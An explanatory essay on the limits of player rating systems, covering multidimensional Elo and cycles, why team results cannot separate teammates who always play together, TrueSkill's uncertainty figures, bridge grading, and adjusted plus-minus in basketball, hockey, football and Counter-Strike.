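The last two terms depend on the angle between the two points as seen from the origin. They are zero if the points lie in the same direction, and they change sign when the players swap places. The 80% cycle needs three equal ratings and three points evenly spaced around a circle: A at (1.27, 0), B at (−0.63, 1.10) and C at (−0.63, −1.10). Each player is then a third of a turn behind the next, and the last two terms give log-odds of ln 4 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

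Balduzzi and colleagues tried multidimensional Elo on eight Go programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. One AlphaGo version beat another 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these pairings. Multidimensional Elo predicted the right one in all three, with win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. However, it fitted three numbers for each program to only 28 pairings, so its close match to the observed win rates is weak evidence of how well it would forecast new ones.

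Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan explain what can go wrong with the method in *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System*. An Elo update can never exceed K, but here the change in a player's point is proportional to the opponent's distance from the origin. Points far from the origin can therefore move further apart, and points near the origin can move closer to it. In one example, two players start with points 0.1 from the origin, at right angles. One player has a true win probability of 60%, but with a step size of 0.9 both points move towards the origin and the forecast tends to 50%. The remedy is to divide each update by the combined length of the two players' vectors.

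They also warn against giving all players the same starting point, as Elo does. Every later point is then a combination of the shared starting vector and one other vector, so the method can't use its extra dimensions. Random starting points avoid this, but two people who analyse the same results will get different numbers for each player. This doesn't affect the forecasts, because rotating all the points together doesn't change any win probability.

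Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan suspect that faults like these are largely why multidimensional Elo has done badly in benchmarks. When data are sparse, the number of games the method needs to learn its estimates seems a better explanation. Their example of shrinkage needs a very large step. With a step of 0.115, which matches K = 20, their formula predicts shrinkage only when the better player wins less than about 51.4% of the games. Their simulation of the corrected method had three players and 4,000 games, and the estimates took about 1,000 games to settle. It shows that the correction works when data are abundant, but a tennis player with 53 matches provides far less data.

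The method also needs results from the right pairings. In one of their examples, A has never played D and B has never played C. Even if the other four win probabilities are known exactly, the simplest multidimensional model allows more than one value for A's chance of beating D. Elo's stricter assumption would give a single value.

Cycles seem to be weak in some sports. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) reports 65.8% accuracy on tennis results for the Bradley–Terry model and 65.2% for a model that allows cycles. One suggested reason is that professionals need to be good all-round, because opponents quickly find and exploit a weakness. StarCraft players, by contrast, can choose different units to counter an opponent.

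### Games that are ordered but not additive

The additive rule can fail even without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that real games often have a consistent order of players, but that their log-odds don't add up. Their three-player example has an all-rounder, player 1, who is slightly better than both of the others, while player 2 crushes player 3. With illustrative probabilities, and with all pairs meeting equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings give these forecasts:

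| Match | True chance of first player | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 against player 2 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Player 1 against player 3 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Player 2 against player 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Player 1 is the favourite in every match, but Elo places player 2 about 77 points higher. Tang, Wang and Jin prove that Elo ranks players by their average win rate when pairings are uniform, and player 2 wins 70% of games overall while player 1 wins 55%.

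Bertrand and colleagues replace the single rating with a strength u and a consistency v:

log-odds of A over B = v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B)

If every consistency v is positive, the player with the higher strength is always the favourite. A low consistency pulls the win probabilities in all of a player's matches towards 50%. Strengths of 1, 0 and −1 with consistencies of 0.08, 2.43 and 1.21 reproduce the three true probabilities above. If some consistencies are negative, the formula can also represent cycles.

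Researchers hid 20% of the pairings in a collection of games between computer players and forecast them from the rest. Averaged over the games, their method had a lower squared error than both Elo and multidimensional Elo. The improvement was largest in games known for cycles, such as Blotto and a simplified form of poker. But the training data were tables of win rates for most of the other pairings, far more information than a sports league provides. The results show that Elo fits these games imperfectly, but not that a forecaster with a few dozen matches per player could correct the misfit.

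Bertrand and colleagues studied human players using 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft games. When they kept only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted consistencies were all positive, as expected in a fully ordered game. StarCraft looked less ordered even among pairs with more than 200 games. Chess may still contain some cycles, since *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites research that found them in games between humans.

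### Matches outside the guarantee

Regret concerns the average over matches that competitors actually played, so it doesn't limit the error in any one match or in a rare type of match. If log loss is 0.2 higher in 2% of matches, the average rises by only 0.004, which is easy to miss when comparing rating systems.

Forecasts for pairs who have never met can be very wrong even when regret and misfit are both zero. Tang, Wang and Jin give an example with five players, where player 1 is the best and player 5 the worst. The only pairings are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5 and 5 against 3. Player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time. Player 2 loses to player 1 99% of the time and beats player 4 only 70% of the time. Because these four pairings form a chain, one set of ratings fits all of them exactly. Those ratings put player 3 about 645 points above player 2, which gives player 2 a 2% chance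 of beating player 3 when the true figure is 60%.

More matches from the same schedule would only reinforce the error. In a simulation of 10,000 games, Tang, Wang and Jin resampled the results to estimate a range for each rating, and the ranges for players 2 and 3 were far apart. If the model is right, such a range, like the sigma in Glicko or TrueSkill, measures the uncertainty from limited results. It doesn't account for the possibility that the additive rule is wrong for a new pairing.

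Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*. If the true log-odds are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different long-run ratings for the same players with the same abilities. Each schedule has unique long-run ratings, provided that a chain of matches connects all the players. Forecasts that work well for one schedule can therefore fail when the schedule changes, for instance when a tournament brings together players from groups that seldom meet.

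A new line-up raises a similar problem, because it has no past results against which to check the forecast.

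## Can results tell apart players who always play together?

No, however many matches they play together.

The additive team model forecasts a match from the difference between the two teams' total strengths. Suppose A and B always play together, and we raise A's strength by any amount δ and lower B's by the same amount. In every match the pair plays, their combined strength is (A + δ) + (B − δ), which is still A + B. In every match they miss, neither strength enters the calculation. All the forecasts stay the same, so the results are exactly as probable as before, and we can't use them to choose between the splits. The sum A + B is identifiable, meaning that enough results could pin it down, but the separate strengths of A and B are not.

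The table gives the first team's probability of winning for three ways of splitting 60 TrueSkill points between the two players in a pair. C, D and E are worth 25 points each and F is worth 27. The difference between two pairs' performances has a standard deviation of 8.33 points.

| Match | A = 30, B = 30 | A = 35, B = 25 | A = 25, B = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against C and D | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
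| A and B against E and F | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| C and E against D and F | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A and C against D and E | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The three splits give the same forecast until A plays without B, so repeating the first three matches, even a thousand times, would not show which split best forecasts the fourth.

Replacing the sum of ratings with another formula does not separate the players either. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multi-class Probability Estimates* (Huang, Weng and Lin, 2006) adds the players' Bradley–Terry strengths instead of their ratings, but moving strength from A to B still leaves the team's total unchanged. If a team were only as good as its better player, results would show how good that player was, but not which of the two it was.

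Some professional pairs come close to always playing together, as the twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin did for the Vancouver Canucks hockey team. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) uses 2.3 million observations of even-strength play from four seasons, and still names the twins as players whom a regression can hardly separate. Online games with temporary teams are at the other extreme. In the data behind *What Drives Team Success?* (2025), the median line-up appeared only once, and the 99th percentile was ten appearances. Teammates mix freely in these games, but the median player had only six matches, so many individual ratings are poor for lack of data.

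### One or two matches apart

A single match apart makes the two players' strengths identifiable in principle if the strengths of the new partner and the opponents are known, but it provides very little evidence. Suppose the pair's total strength is known to be 60, and A is equally likely to be worth 35 or 25. If A and a new partner, C, then beat D and E, the probability that A is the stronger of the old pair rises from 0.50 to 0.64. A second win against the same opponents raises it to 0.76. A defeat in the first match would be more informative, lowering the probability from 0.50 to 0.19, because a strong A would seldom lose.

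A winning margin on the same point scale would be more informative. If A is really worth 35, the margin from one match played apart identifies the right player 73% of the time. Two matches raise this to 80% and ten to 97%.

When the evidence consists of only a few minutes or matches, small chance events decide which player gets the credit. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) gives an invented ten-minute basketball game in which five players take turns in line-ups of three. A always plays with B, but B plays one minute without A, and the team loses that minute by two points. An ordinary regression, which divides the scoring margins among the players, gives A a value of +2 and B a value of 0. If the team had lost that minute by one point, both players would get +1, and if the minute had ended level, A would get 0 and B would get +2. The pair's total is 2 in all three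 cases, but the ranking of A and B depends entirely on that one minute. Ridge regression, which penalises large values, gives A 1.64 and B 0.35 for the original game.

### When do results have only one explanation?

Huang, Lin and Weng (2008), in *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons*, give a general condition that results must meet to determine each player's strength. They represent the matches as a table with a row for each match and a column for each player. An entry is 1 if the player was on the first team, −1 if the player was on the second, and 0 if the player was absent. The strengths that best fit the results are unique only if the table's rank equals the number of players. The rank is the number of columns left after removing, one at a time, each column that is a combination of the others. Two players who always appear together have identical columns, so the rank is less than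 the number of players. Huang and colleagues treat such players as one "virtual player", because the results can determine only their combined strength.

Matches between teams of equal size cannot satisfy this condition, because adding the same constant to every player's rating changes no forecast. The highest possible rank is one below the number of players, which is enough to determine every difference between players' ratings and therefore to forecast results.

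A league of ten five-player teams has 50 individual strengths to estimate. If nobody changes team all season, the results can determine only nine independent differences between the teams' total strengths. Playing each fixture twenty times would make the estimates of those differences more precise but wouldn't separate the strengths of teammates.

If a team replaces player E with F and keeps the other four, the change in its results measures only the difference between E and F. The other four are still one virtual player. To separate all five, F would have to replace each of them in turn.

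In games for pairs, whether results can separate the players depends on who has partnered whom. Suppose the results have fixed the total rating of every pair that has played together. If A has partnered only B and C, and they have partnered only A, then raising A's rating by δ and lowering B's and C's by δ leaves both totals unchanged. The results show whether B is better than C, but not how either compares with A. The same problem can arise with four players, even when each has two partners. If A plays with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, then raising A and C by δ and lowering B and D by δ leaves all four totals unchanged.

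Results can separate three players who all partner one another. If one player's grade were raised, both partners' grades would have to fall to keep their averages with that player the same, but then the average of those two would fall as well. The same reasoning works for any loop with an odd number of players. The English Bridge Union's *National Grading Scheme* (2022), which grades individual bridge players from the scores of their partnerships, gives a real example. A partnership's grade should be the average of the two players' grades. Beth and Paul averaged 56 together, Beth and Vera 54, and Paul and Vera 63. The only grades that fit are 47 for Beth, 65 for Paul and 61 for Vera. The partnerships had played so few hands that each figure could be wrong by about 6 points.

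Microsoft tells TrueSkill players that the system cannot distinguish two friends who only play together, but can identify the better one if either also plays with someone else. The second claim is true only if the results connect that third player to a wider network of partners. If the third player has never played with anyone else, the results still fit more than one set of strengths for the three. A large online game has enough odd loops (such as three players who have each partnered the other two) to avoid the problem, but a club or a small league may not.

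#### A unique answer can still be wrong

Huang and colleagues ranked the partnerships at the 2005 Bermuda Bowl, a world championship in bridge. Two partnerships from one country play a match against two from another, so the analysis treats each partnership as an individual and each country's pair of partnerships as a team of two. The preliminary stage had 231 matches and 69 partnerships. Jordan used the same two partnerships in all 21 of its matches, and all six ranking methods put them in neighbouring places, ranging from 57th and 58th to 67th and 68th. Four of the six methods were new, and these add a small penalty that pulls strengths towards zero. The penalty makes the answer unique, but it also treats the two partnerships alike, so their equal estimated strengths come from the penalty rather than from the match results.

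Most countries rotated three partnerships, so the results could tell the partnerships apart, but the estimates still forecast poorly. When Huang and colleagues fitted the six methods to 162 matches and used them to predict the other 69, all six did hardly better than guessing. They suggest this was because each pair of countries met only once, so the opposing partnerships in a test match had never met in the matches used for fitting.

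Even unlimited data would give wrong strengths if the additive model were false. The English Bridge Union illustrates this with invented twins, Amy and Annie, who play especially well together. They average 54 as a pair, and each averages 50 with Bill. The only solution is 54 for each twin and 46 for Bill. Bill's grade is too low because the twins' understanding of each other counts as individual skill. The mistake can't be detected from the three results, because the grades fit them perfectly, but it would matter as soon as Bill found another partner.

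Adding a term for each pair's chemistry makes the problem harder because it adds more unknowns. *Task-Specific Affinity and Team Assignment* (2025), which studies elite bobsleigh crews, lists reasons other than chemistry why a pairing might do unusually well, including luck, a non-additive relation between skill and speed, and coaches choosing who rides together. Its estimates of chemistry therefore depend on explicit assumptions about how coaches make these choices.

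Football is also a hard case because teams have eleven players and clubs change only a few between matches. *A rating model for individual player qualities based on team results* (Babič, 2017) estimates an attacking and a defensive strength for each footballer from team results alone. Babič reports useful results from both a subjective and an objective test. Estimating two strengths per player doubles the number of unknowns, so the estimates for teammates who rarely play apart must rely heavily on the model's starting assumptions.

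### What TrueSkill stores for a fixed pair

TrueSkill starts with a bell curve for each player's skill, so unlike a plain regression it always produces an answer. Its sigma, the uncertainty it reports for each player, can mislead because it shrinks with every match, even when the matches contain no information about how the pair's strength divides.

A simplified case shows the size of the error. Two newcomers, A and B, each start with the default sigma of 8.33 and play ten matches on the same team. The opponents' strength is known, nobody's skill changes, and the system uses the margin between the two teams' performances instead of only the winner. The following figures are calculated from the model, not measured from real players.

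Exact inference is easiest to follow with the pair's total, A + B, and the difference, A − B. Each starts with a variance of 2 × 69.4 = 138.9. Every match measures the total with a noise variance of 4β², which is also 69.4. Adding the precisions, which are the reciprocals of the variances, gives the variance of the total after ten matches:

1 / (1/138.9 + 10/69.4) = 6.61

The pair's total therefore has a sigma of 2.57. The difference keeps its variance of 138.9 because no match measures it. A's strength is half the sum of the total and the difference, so it has a variance of (6.61 + 138.9)/4 = 36.4 and a sigma of 6.03. Infinitely many matches would lower that sigma only to 5.89. The limit is higher for larger teams, at 7.45 in a fixed team of five and 7.95 in a football eleven.

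After these ten matches the estimates of A and B have a correlation of −0.91. If A turns out to be better than expected, B must be worse by nearly the same amount. TrueSkill can't record this, because it keeps a separate sigma for each player and drops the covariances. This shortcut is practical, since a million players would have about 500 billion covariances.

With separate bookkeeping, each player's variance v changes after a match to

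new v = v − v²/(2v + 69.4)

| Matches together | Each player, exact | Each player, separate | Pair's total, exact | Pair's total, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 6.80 | 6.80 | 9.62 |
| 2 | 6.45 | 5.75 | 5.27 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 6.15 | 4.02 | 3.55 | 5.69 |
| 10 | 6.03 | 2.85 | 2.57 | 4.03 |
| 50 | 5.92 | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.72 |

The two methods give the same estimates for each player after one match, because the newcomers' strengths were independent before it. From the second match on, separate bookkeeping understates the uncertainty about each player and overstates the uncertainty about the pair. After ten matches it gives each player a sigma of 2.85 instead of 6.03, and the pair a sigma of 4.03 instead of 2.57.

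Rewriting the update shows where the false confidence comes from:

1/(new v) = 1/v + 1/(v + 69.4)

This is the formula for measuring A directly, with B's uncertainty as extra noise. As B's sigma falls, A seems to be measured more precisely, and vice versa, so both estimates become firmer even though the two have never played apart.

These figures can be checked by tracking the actual errors through the ten updates for pairs drawn at random from TrueSkill's starting distribution. Individual ratings have a typical error of 6.09 points, more than twice the reported 2.85. A range that should contain a player's true strength 95% of the time contains it about 64% of the time. The estimate of the pair's total has a typical error of 3.11 points, smaller than the reported 4.03 but larger than the 2.57 that exact inference achieves.

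Real TrueSkill uses only wins, losses and draws, which carry less information than margins. Repeating the calculation with wins and losses, and with opponents chosen so that every forecast is even, gives each player a sigma of 3.7 after ten matches, compared with an exact figure of 6.1. The pair's total has a sigma of 5.3, compared with an exact figure of 3.5. As with margins, the method greatly understates the uncertainty about each player and overstates the uncertainty about the pair's total.

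While A and B stay together, all this does little harm. Forecasts are the same however their total is split between them, but overstating the uncertainty about that total makes forecasts slightly too cautious. If the pair's estimated lead over known opponents is 10 points, the forecast after ten matches is 0.86 when it should be 0.87.

### The cost of a transfer

The split starts to matter when one of the players leaves. Suppose TrueSkill rates A and B at 30 each, and their true total is 60. A then joins C, worth 25, to face a pair worth 50, as in the last row of the first table. Ignoring rating uncertainty, the forecast gives A and C a 73% chance of winning. If A is worth 35, the true probability is 88%, and if A is worth 25, it is 50%. A's past matches, all played with B, fit all three values equally well.

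The wrong forecast adds 0.076 to the expected log loss of that match if A is worth 35, and 0.114 if A is worth 25. These increases are about 10 and 14 times the average gap between Elo and Glicko-2 in *EsportsBench*. The error doubles if A and B both leave, join equally strong partners and meet as opponents. The forecast is then 50%, but the team with the better of the two has an 88% chance of winning.

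Two newcomers drawn at random from TrueSkill's starting distribution differ by at least 10 points about 40% of the time. Real partners are probably closer in skill, since people often choose teammates of their own standard and clubs recruit for a particular level. An equal split is therefore probably a better guess than the starting distribution implies, but it remains uncertain.

Correct sigmas would hardly improve the first forecast after a transfer. If A is equally likely to be worth 35 or 25, the best possible forecast is 69%. Using it instead of 73% lowers the expected log loss by only 0.003, while not knowing which player was stronger adds 0.092 to it. Avoiding that 0.092 would require information that the team's results don't contain.

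Correct sigmas are more useful in later matches, because they determine how fast a rating moves. Suppose that after the pair's ten matches together, A plays five with a new partner, and the strengths of the new partner and the opponents are known. With the exact sigma of 6.03, those five matches remove 72% of the error in A's rating on average. With TrueSkill's sigma of 2.85, they remove only 37%. If A's true skill is 35, the rating reaches about 33.6 under exact inference and 31.8 under TrueSkill. The forecasts for the same match against a pair worth 50 are then about 85% and 79%, compared with a true probability of 88%.

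The missing correlation also matters for the player who stays behind. If A's new team beats expectations by 10 points in its first match, exact inference raises A by 3.4 points and lowers B by 3.1, although B did not play. That match lowers sigma from 6.03 to 4.89 for A and 5.10 for B, and a second match lowers it to 4.21 and 4.58. TrueSkill does not change B's rating until B plays again. Szczecinski and Tihon point out that changing the ratings of absent players may look odd and is hard to justify in online games, where the set of players keeps changing. For a pair that has just separated, however, the change follows directly from the evidence, and a forecaster can apply it by hand.

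### Regular partners in English bridge

The English Bridge Union has dealt with this problem for thousands of real pairs. It gives each member a grade that estimates the percentage score they would average with an equally good partner against an average field. The average grade is about 50, and the standard deviation between players is 5 to 6 points. After each session, the scheme compares the pair's score with the score expected from the average of their two grades, and adjusts both partners' grades by the same amount.

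Two people who have only ever played with each other therefore have the same grade. The union counted about 1,000 such pairs. Another 3,000 or so played together more than 85% of the time, but not always. A few sessions with other partners could open a gap between their grades, and later sessions together would preserve it because they changed both grades by the same amount. In extreme cases the gap reached 20 points. Members called this the "Aces and Eights" issue, because the scheme names its grade bands after playing cards.

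Steven and Mary, a married couple, had grades of 60 and 47 although they played nearly all their bridge together. In two years, Steven played four sessions with other partners and Mary played 14. Steven scored 75.25% in one of his four sessions, with a partner whose strength was around 57 but whom the new scheme still assumed to be about 50. The union nevertheless concluded that the gap between the couple's grades reflected their results, and put the gap's likely error at about 5 points either way.

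That margin is plausible. By the union's formula, luck gives a 24-hand session a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Since a pair's expected score depends on the average of two grades, one session measures an individual's grade only to within about 13 points, even if the partner's grade is correct. Combining Steven's four sessions and Mary's 14 with the pair's known average gives the gap a standard error of about 6 points. A 13-point gap is therefore unlikely to be chance for a couple picked at random. But among 3,000 such pairs, luck alone would give about 90 a gap this large relative to its standard error, and those pairs are the most likely to complain.

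In April 2013 the union began to pull the grades of regular partners together. If both had played more than 85% of their sessions with each other, the calculation for each new session moved their grades three quarters of the way towards the pair's average before adding the adjustment for the result. Because a grade averages many sessions, the gap closed gradually. In March 2018 the union lowered the threshold to 80% and made the convergence faster.

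The union also records arguments against such a rule. If one partner really is better, the rule takes away grade points that player has earned and gives the weaker partner too high a grade, which raises the score expected of anyone else who plays with them. The rule also gradually discards the results of sessions apart, which are the only evidence of how the partners differ. For forecasting, the rule is still better than preserving a gap that may rest on two or three lucky sessions, but it closes a gap based on ten sessions apart as quickly as one based on a single session. A system that stored the correlation between the partners could give the ten sessions more weight.

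## What extra information can separate teammates?

The score during each part of a match can help tell teammates apart, as can individual statistics such as kills, shots and steals. In basketball, substitutions split up regular partners for a few minutes at a time, so one game contains many short contests between different line-ups. Individual statistics can distinguish even teammates who always play together, if those statistics are related to winning.

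### Adjusted plus-minus

A player's plus-minus is the number of points or goals that the team scored, minus the number it conceded, while that player was in the game. It flatters weak players who have strong teammates. In 2004 Rosenbaum proposed a correction for basketball called adjusted plus-minus, which Terner and Franks (2020) describe in *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball*. The method divides games into stints, the stretches of play between substitutions, and fits one equation to all of them:

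margin = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

The margin is the home team's points minus the away team's during the stint, scaled to a fixed amount of play. As in Huang and colleagues' table of matches, x is 1 for a home player, −1 for an away player and 0 for anyone off the court. β₀ is the home advantage, and the other βs are the players' ratings in points. This is the additive team model applied to stints instead of whole matches. The usual fitting method, least squares, finds the ratings that minimize the sum of squared errors.

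Suppose a team has three players, A, B and C, and uses two at a time against average opponents, who count as zero. Per 48 minutes, it outscores opponents by 6 points with A and B, outscores them by 2 with A and C, and loses by 2 with B and C:

A + B = 6, A + C = 2, B + C = −2

The only solution is A = 5, B = 1 and C = −3. If each pair plays for the same length of time, the unadjusted plus-minus figures are 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. C looks average only because C's partners were worth a mean of 3 points.

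Luck also affects real margins, with a standard deviation of roughly 12 points over 48 minutes in professional basketball. If each pair plays 1,000 minutes, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of 3.7 points. If A and B instead play 2,900 of the 3,000 minutes together, and each plays only 50 minutes with C, the standard error of the gap rises to 16.6 points, because only the 100 minutes they play apart help to estimate it. The standard error of A and B's total falls from 2.6 to 1.5 points.

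Another hockey example is Pavel Datsyuk, who spent 90% of his power-play time (when the opponents had a player in the penalty box) alongside Nicklas Lidstrom. Using least squares, Macdonald estimated Datsyuk's attacking contribution at below zero and Lidstrom's at about 4.0 goals per 60 minutes, although Datsyuk was among the best forwards in the league.

### Why football is harder

Football offers far fewer comparisons between line-ups than basketball. Kharrat, López Peña and McHale (2017), in *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer*, divided 20,868 matches from 11 European leagues into 129,988 segments, about six per match, each with the same players on the pitch throughout. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, logged the line-ups in 2,179 basketball games from 1984 to 1996 by watching video, because the league kept no such records at the time.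 The stretches between line-up changes averaged about 3.4 possessions per team, so there were roughly 30 per game.

In the football data, each team could make at most three substitutions per match, and two centre-backs often played nearly every minute of a season together. A typical match also has fewer than three goals, so more than half of its segments must be goalless.

Rating players on more frequent events can reduce the noise. Macdonald replaced goals with shots, which are about ten times as common, and the standard error of Alex Ovechkin's even-strength attacking rating fell from 0.18 to 0.07 goals per 60 minutes. But shot counts don't measure finishing skill. Kharrat and colleagues used expected goals, which count each shot by its estimated chance of scoring. They also tried expected league points, so that a goal for a team already leading 3–0 counts for little. These measures give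 more information per minute, but they still can't separate teammates who always play together.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared ratings, which gives

ratings = (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀWy

X has a row for each stint and a column for each player, y holds the margins, W gives longer stints more weight, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives least squares. If two players always appear together, least squares has no unique solution, but any positive λ gives one.

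The penalty is equivalent to a prior, a belief held before seeing the data. It assumes that players' strengths follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and

λ = σ²/τ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in one unit of play. With the noise assumed above and a τ of 3 points, λ is 768 minutes. Each player effectively starts with 768 minutes of evidence of being average.

The table applies this to A and B. It assumes that the margins in the example stay the same however the minutes are divided.

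| Minutes for A+B, A+C, B+C | Least squares: A, B | Standard error of the gap | Ridge: A, B | Uncertainty of the gap under ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 5.0, 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.1, 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2,900, 50, 50 | 5.0, 1.0 | 16.6 | 2.8, 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 3,000, 0, 0 | no unique answer | unlimited | 2.7, 2.7 | 4.2 |

When A and B never play apart, ridge rates them equally because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares. Two ratings of 3 give 18, while 5 and 1 give 26. Kharrat and colleagues call equal ratings "intuitively correct" for a pair of centre-backs who always play together. The equal split is a sensible guess, but, as with the two Jordanian bridge partnerships, it comes from the penalty and not from the results. The uncertainty about the gap between A and B is 4.2 points under the prior alone and still 4.2 after 3,000 minutes together. Terner and Franks warn that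 the ratings of players who often share the court depend on exactly which penalty the analyst chooses. The lasso, which penalises absolute values instead of squares, tends to credit one such player and ignore the other.

Ridge regression does remove absurd estimates. It rates Datsyuk at 0.77 goals per 60 minutes on the power play and Lidstrom at 1.37. Macdonald found that most ridge ratings were more consistent from year to year than least-squares ratings. But consistency is a weak test of how ridge divides credit, because partners who stay together for years will receive a similar split every season even if it is wrong.

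Forecasts of team results don't test the split of credit between teammates either. Kharrat and colleagues forecast matches from the average rating of each starting eleven and got a Brier score of 0.292, against 0.295 for a bookmaker's odds. They had chosen λ to minimise this score, and the difference was no larger than its variation between test runs. Even a clearly better score than the bookmaker's would be little evidence of how good each of two centre-backs is if they always start together, because the split between them doesn't affect the forecasts.

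### Jordan and Pippen

Teammates' ratings can still be very uncertain, as they are for the 1991–92 Chicago Bulls. Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen shared more than 90% of their stints in the games that Jacobs logged. Jacobs estimates Jordan's rating that season at +8.9 points per 100 possessions, with a 95% interval from +0.4 to +17.3. Pippen's interval is −5.8 to +11.0, so he could have been a star or well below average. The team's strength is much less uncertain, as its most-used five players outscored opponents by 14.4 points per 100 possessions over 1,851 possessions.

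Pooling 12 seasons narrows Jordan's interval to between +5.8 and +11.9. Jacobs considers Jordan's first place unambiguous, but Magic Johnson's interval, from +3.6 to +10.5, overlaps with his. Bill Cartwright, the Bulls' starting centre, ranks 997th of 1,012 in the pooled ratings, at −2.35, although his rating for 1991–92 alone is 0.00. Jacobs attributes Cartwright's low pooled rating to the time he shared on court with Jordan, who gets most of the credit for the team's success.

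The choice of λ adds to the doubt. Jacobs's draft gives it as 1,125 for 1991–92 in one place and 5,134 in another. For the same noise, the smaller value implies that players' strengths vary about twice as widely. Jacobs also sets λ in proportion to the share of the season's games logged. That is hard to reconcile with reading λ as a prior, because a larger λ implies that players are more alike, and logging more games doesn't make them so.

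### Line-ups that never change during a match

Professional Counter-Strike teams normally keep the same five players throughout a match, so each match provides only one row of data. Xu and Moka (2024), in *Rating Players of Counter-Strike*, applied adjusted plus-minus to major events from 2018 to 2023, using the difference in rounds won as the margin. They left out players with fewer than 50 matches, fitted their models to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

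Ridge regression's predictions of players' plus-minus did not correlate significantly with the actual figures (p = 0.57). A Bayesian model that started from Rating 2.0, a popular score based on players' individual statistics, did better (p = 0.033). This is weak support for adding individual statistics, because a p-value doesn't measure how strong a correlation is. Teammates also have nearly the same plus-minus, so the players aren't independent evidence.

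A third model, the elastic net, combines the ridge and lasso penalties and predicts only who wins. It had by far the smallest p-value, but for win rates instead of margins. Its ratings for four players who were teammates for years at Gambit and then Cloud9 differ sharply from the Bayesian ones:

| Player | Rank by Rating 2.0 | Bayesian rating | Elastic net rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| sh1ro | 3 | 0.350 | removed by the penalty |
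| ax1Le | 8 | 0.323 | 0.562 |
| nafany | 95 | 0.096 | −0.171 |
| interz | 106 | 0.045 | 0.081 |

The Bayesian ratings put the four in the same order as Rating 2.0, but the elastic net gives no credit to sh1ro, the best of them by individual statistics. Both models used results from the same events, so much of the disagreement probably comes from their assumptions about how to divide credit for a shared record.

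### TrueSkill 2

*TrueSkill 2* (2018) describes an extension of TrueSkill that uses the match result along with each player's experience, membership in a squad (a group of friends who join matches together), kills, tendency to quit, and skill in other game modes. The extended model predicted the results of Halo 5 matches with 68% accuracy, compared with 52% for TrueSkill.

The 68% is for all the additions together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. Squad membership can account for people playing better with friends, but it is the same for everyone in the squad, so it can't separate them. Kills, experience and skill in other modes can differ between two friends who always play together. Microsoft says that TrueSkill 2 uses individual scores to weight each player's contribution to the team, and so learns a newcomer's skill much faster.

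Part of the 16-point gain may also come from how the matches were arranged. If Halo 5's matchmaking used ratings similar to TrueSkill's to pair evenly rated teams, TrueSkill would have had little basis for predicting the winner, whereas a system with other information could still identify the stronger side. The gain could be much smaller in a league with a fixed schedule.

Individual statistics such as kill counts can separate two players who always play together. If two TrueSkill newcomers always play on the same team, match results alone leave the standard deviation of the gap between their skills at its starting value of 11.8 points, however many matches they play. If the difference between their kill counts, converted to skill points, also measures the true gap with a random error of 20 points per match, the standard deviation falls to 5.6 points after ten matches and 2.8 after 50.

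### What the statistics leave out

That calculation assumes that kills measure skill equally well for both players. Suppose B's job is to protect A, which adds 5 points to A's apparent lead. More matches won't remove this error, but the reported uncertainty will keep shrinking. Kill counts are still useful if partners' true skills often differ by 10 points or more. But if the true gaps have a standard deviation of only 4 points, a system that ignores the players' roles will do worse after about 45 matches than one that rates the partners as equal.

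Individual statistics can miss part of what a player contributes. Terner and Franks discuss a basketball measure that values what players do with the ball but misses defence, and the screens and cuts that draw defenders away from a teammate. Adjusted plus-minus includes all of these, because they affect the score. In Counter-Strike, Xu and Moka point out that some players direct the team at the expense of their own scores. They found no significant relationship between Rating 2.0 and plus-minus (p = 0.293) and concluded that Rating 2.0 neglects many contributions. But teammates share most of their plus-minus, while Rating 2.0 is meant to tell them apart, so the relationship could be weak even if Rating 2.0 were accurate.

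Players can also manipulate statistics. Activision explains in *Call of Duty Matchmaking Series 2* (2024) that players could lower their ratio of kills to deaths by killing themselves, and so get easier opponents. Counting only deaths caused by enemies prevents this, but a player with ten kills and one death still has the same ratio whether they got those results over a full match or in its last minute. Activision says it keeps revising its measures for each game mode.

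The people who record statistics make mistakes too. The official record of a 1988 game in Chicago credits the Bulls with ten steals, but Jacobs reviewed the film and found that only seven of the opponents' turnovers could have been steals. Jordan had two steals and was credited with five, while his teammate Charles Oakley had four and was credited with three. In that era the home team employed the scorekeepers.

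One reply to these objections is to estimate each statistic's value from results. Jacobs proposes fitting adjusted ratings to ordinary game statistics and centring each player's prior on the predicted rating instead of zero. Players who often change partners would supply most of the evidence about the value of a steal, and the model would apply that value to everyone. Results can then correct the prior for teammates who sometimes play apart. For partners who never separate, the statistics alone determine how credit is split between them, so the method works only if a steal is worth the same for them as for everyone else.

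Terner and Franks suggest basing the prior on playing time or position. Coaches give more minutes to players they value, perhaps for qualities missing from the statistics. But playing time can't separate two partners who play the same minutes.

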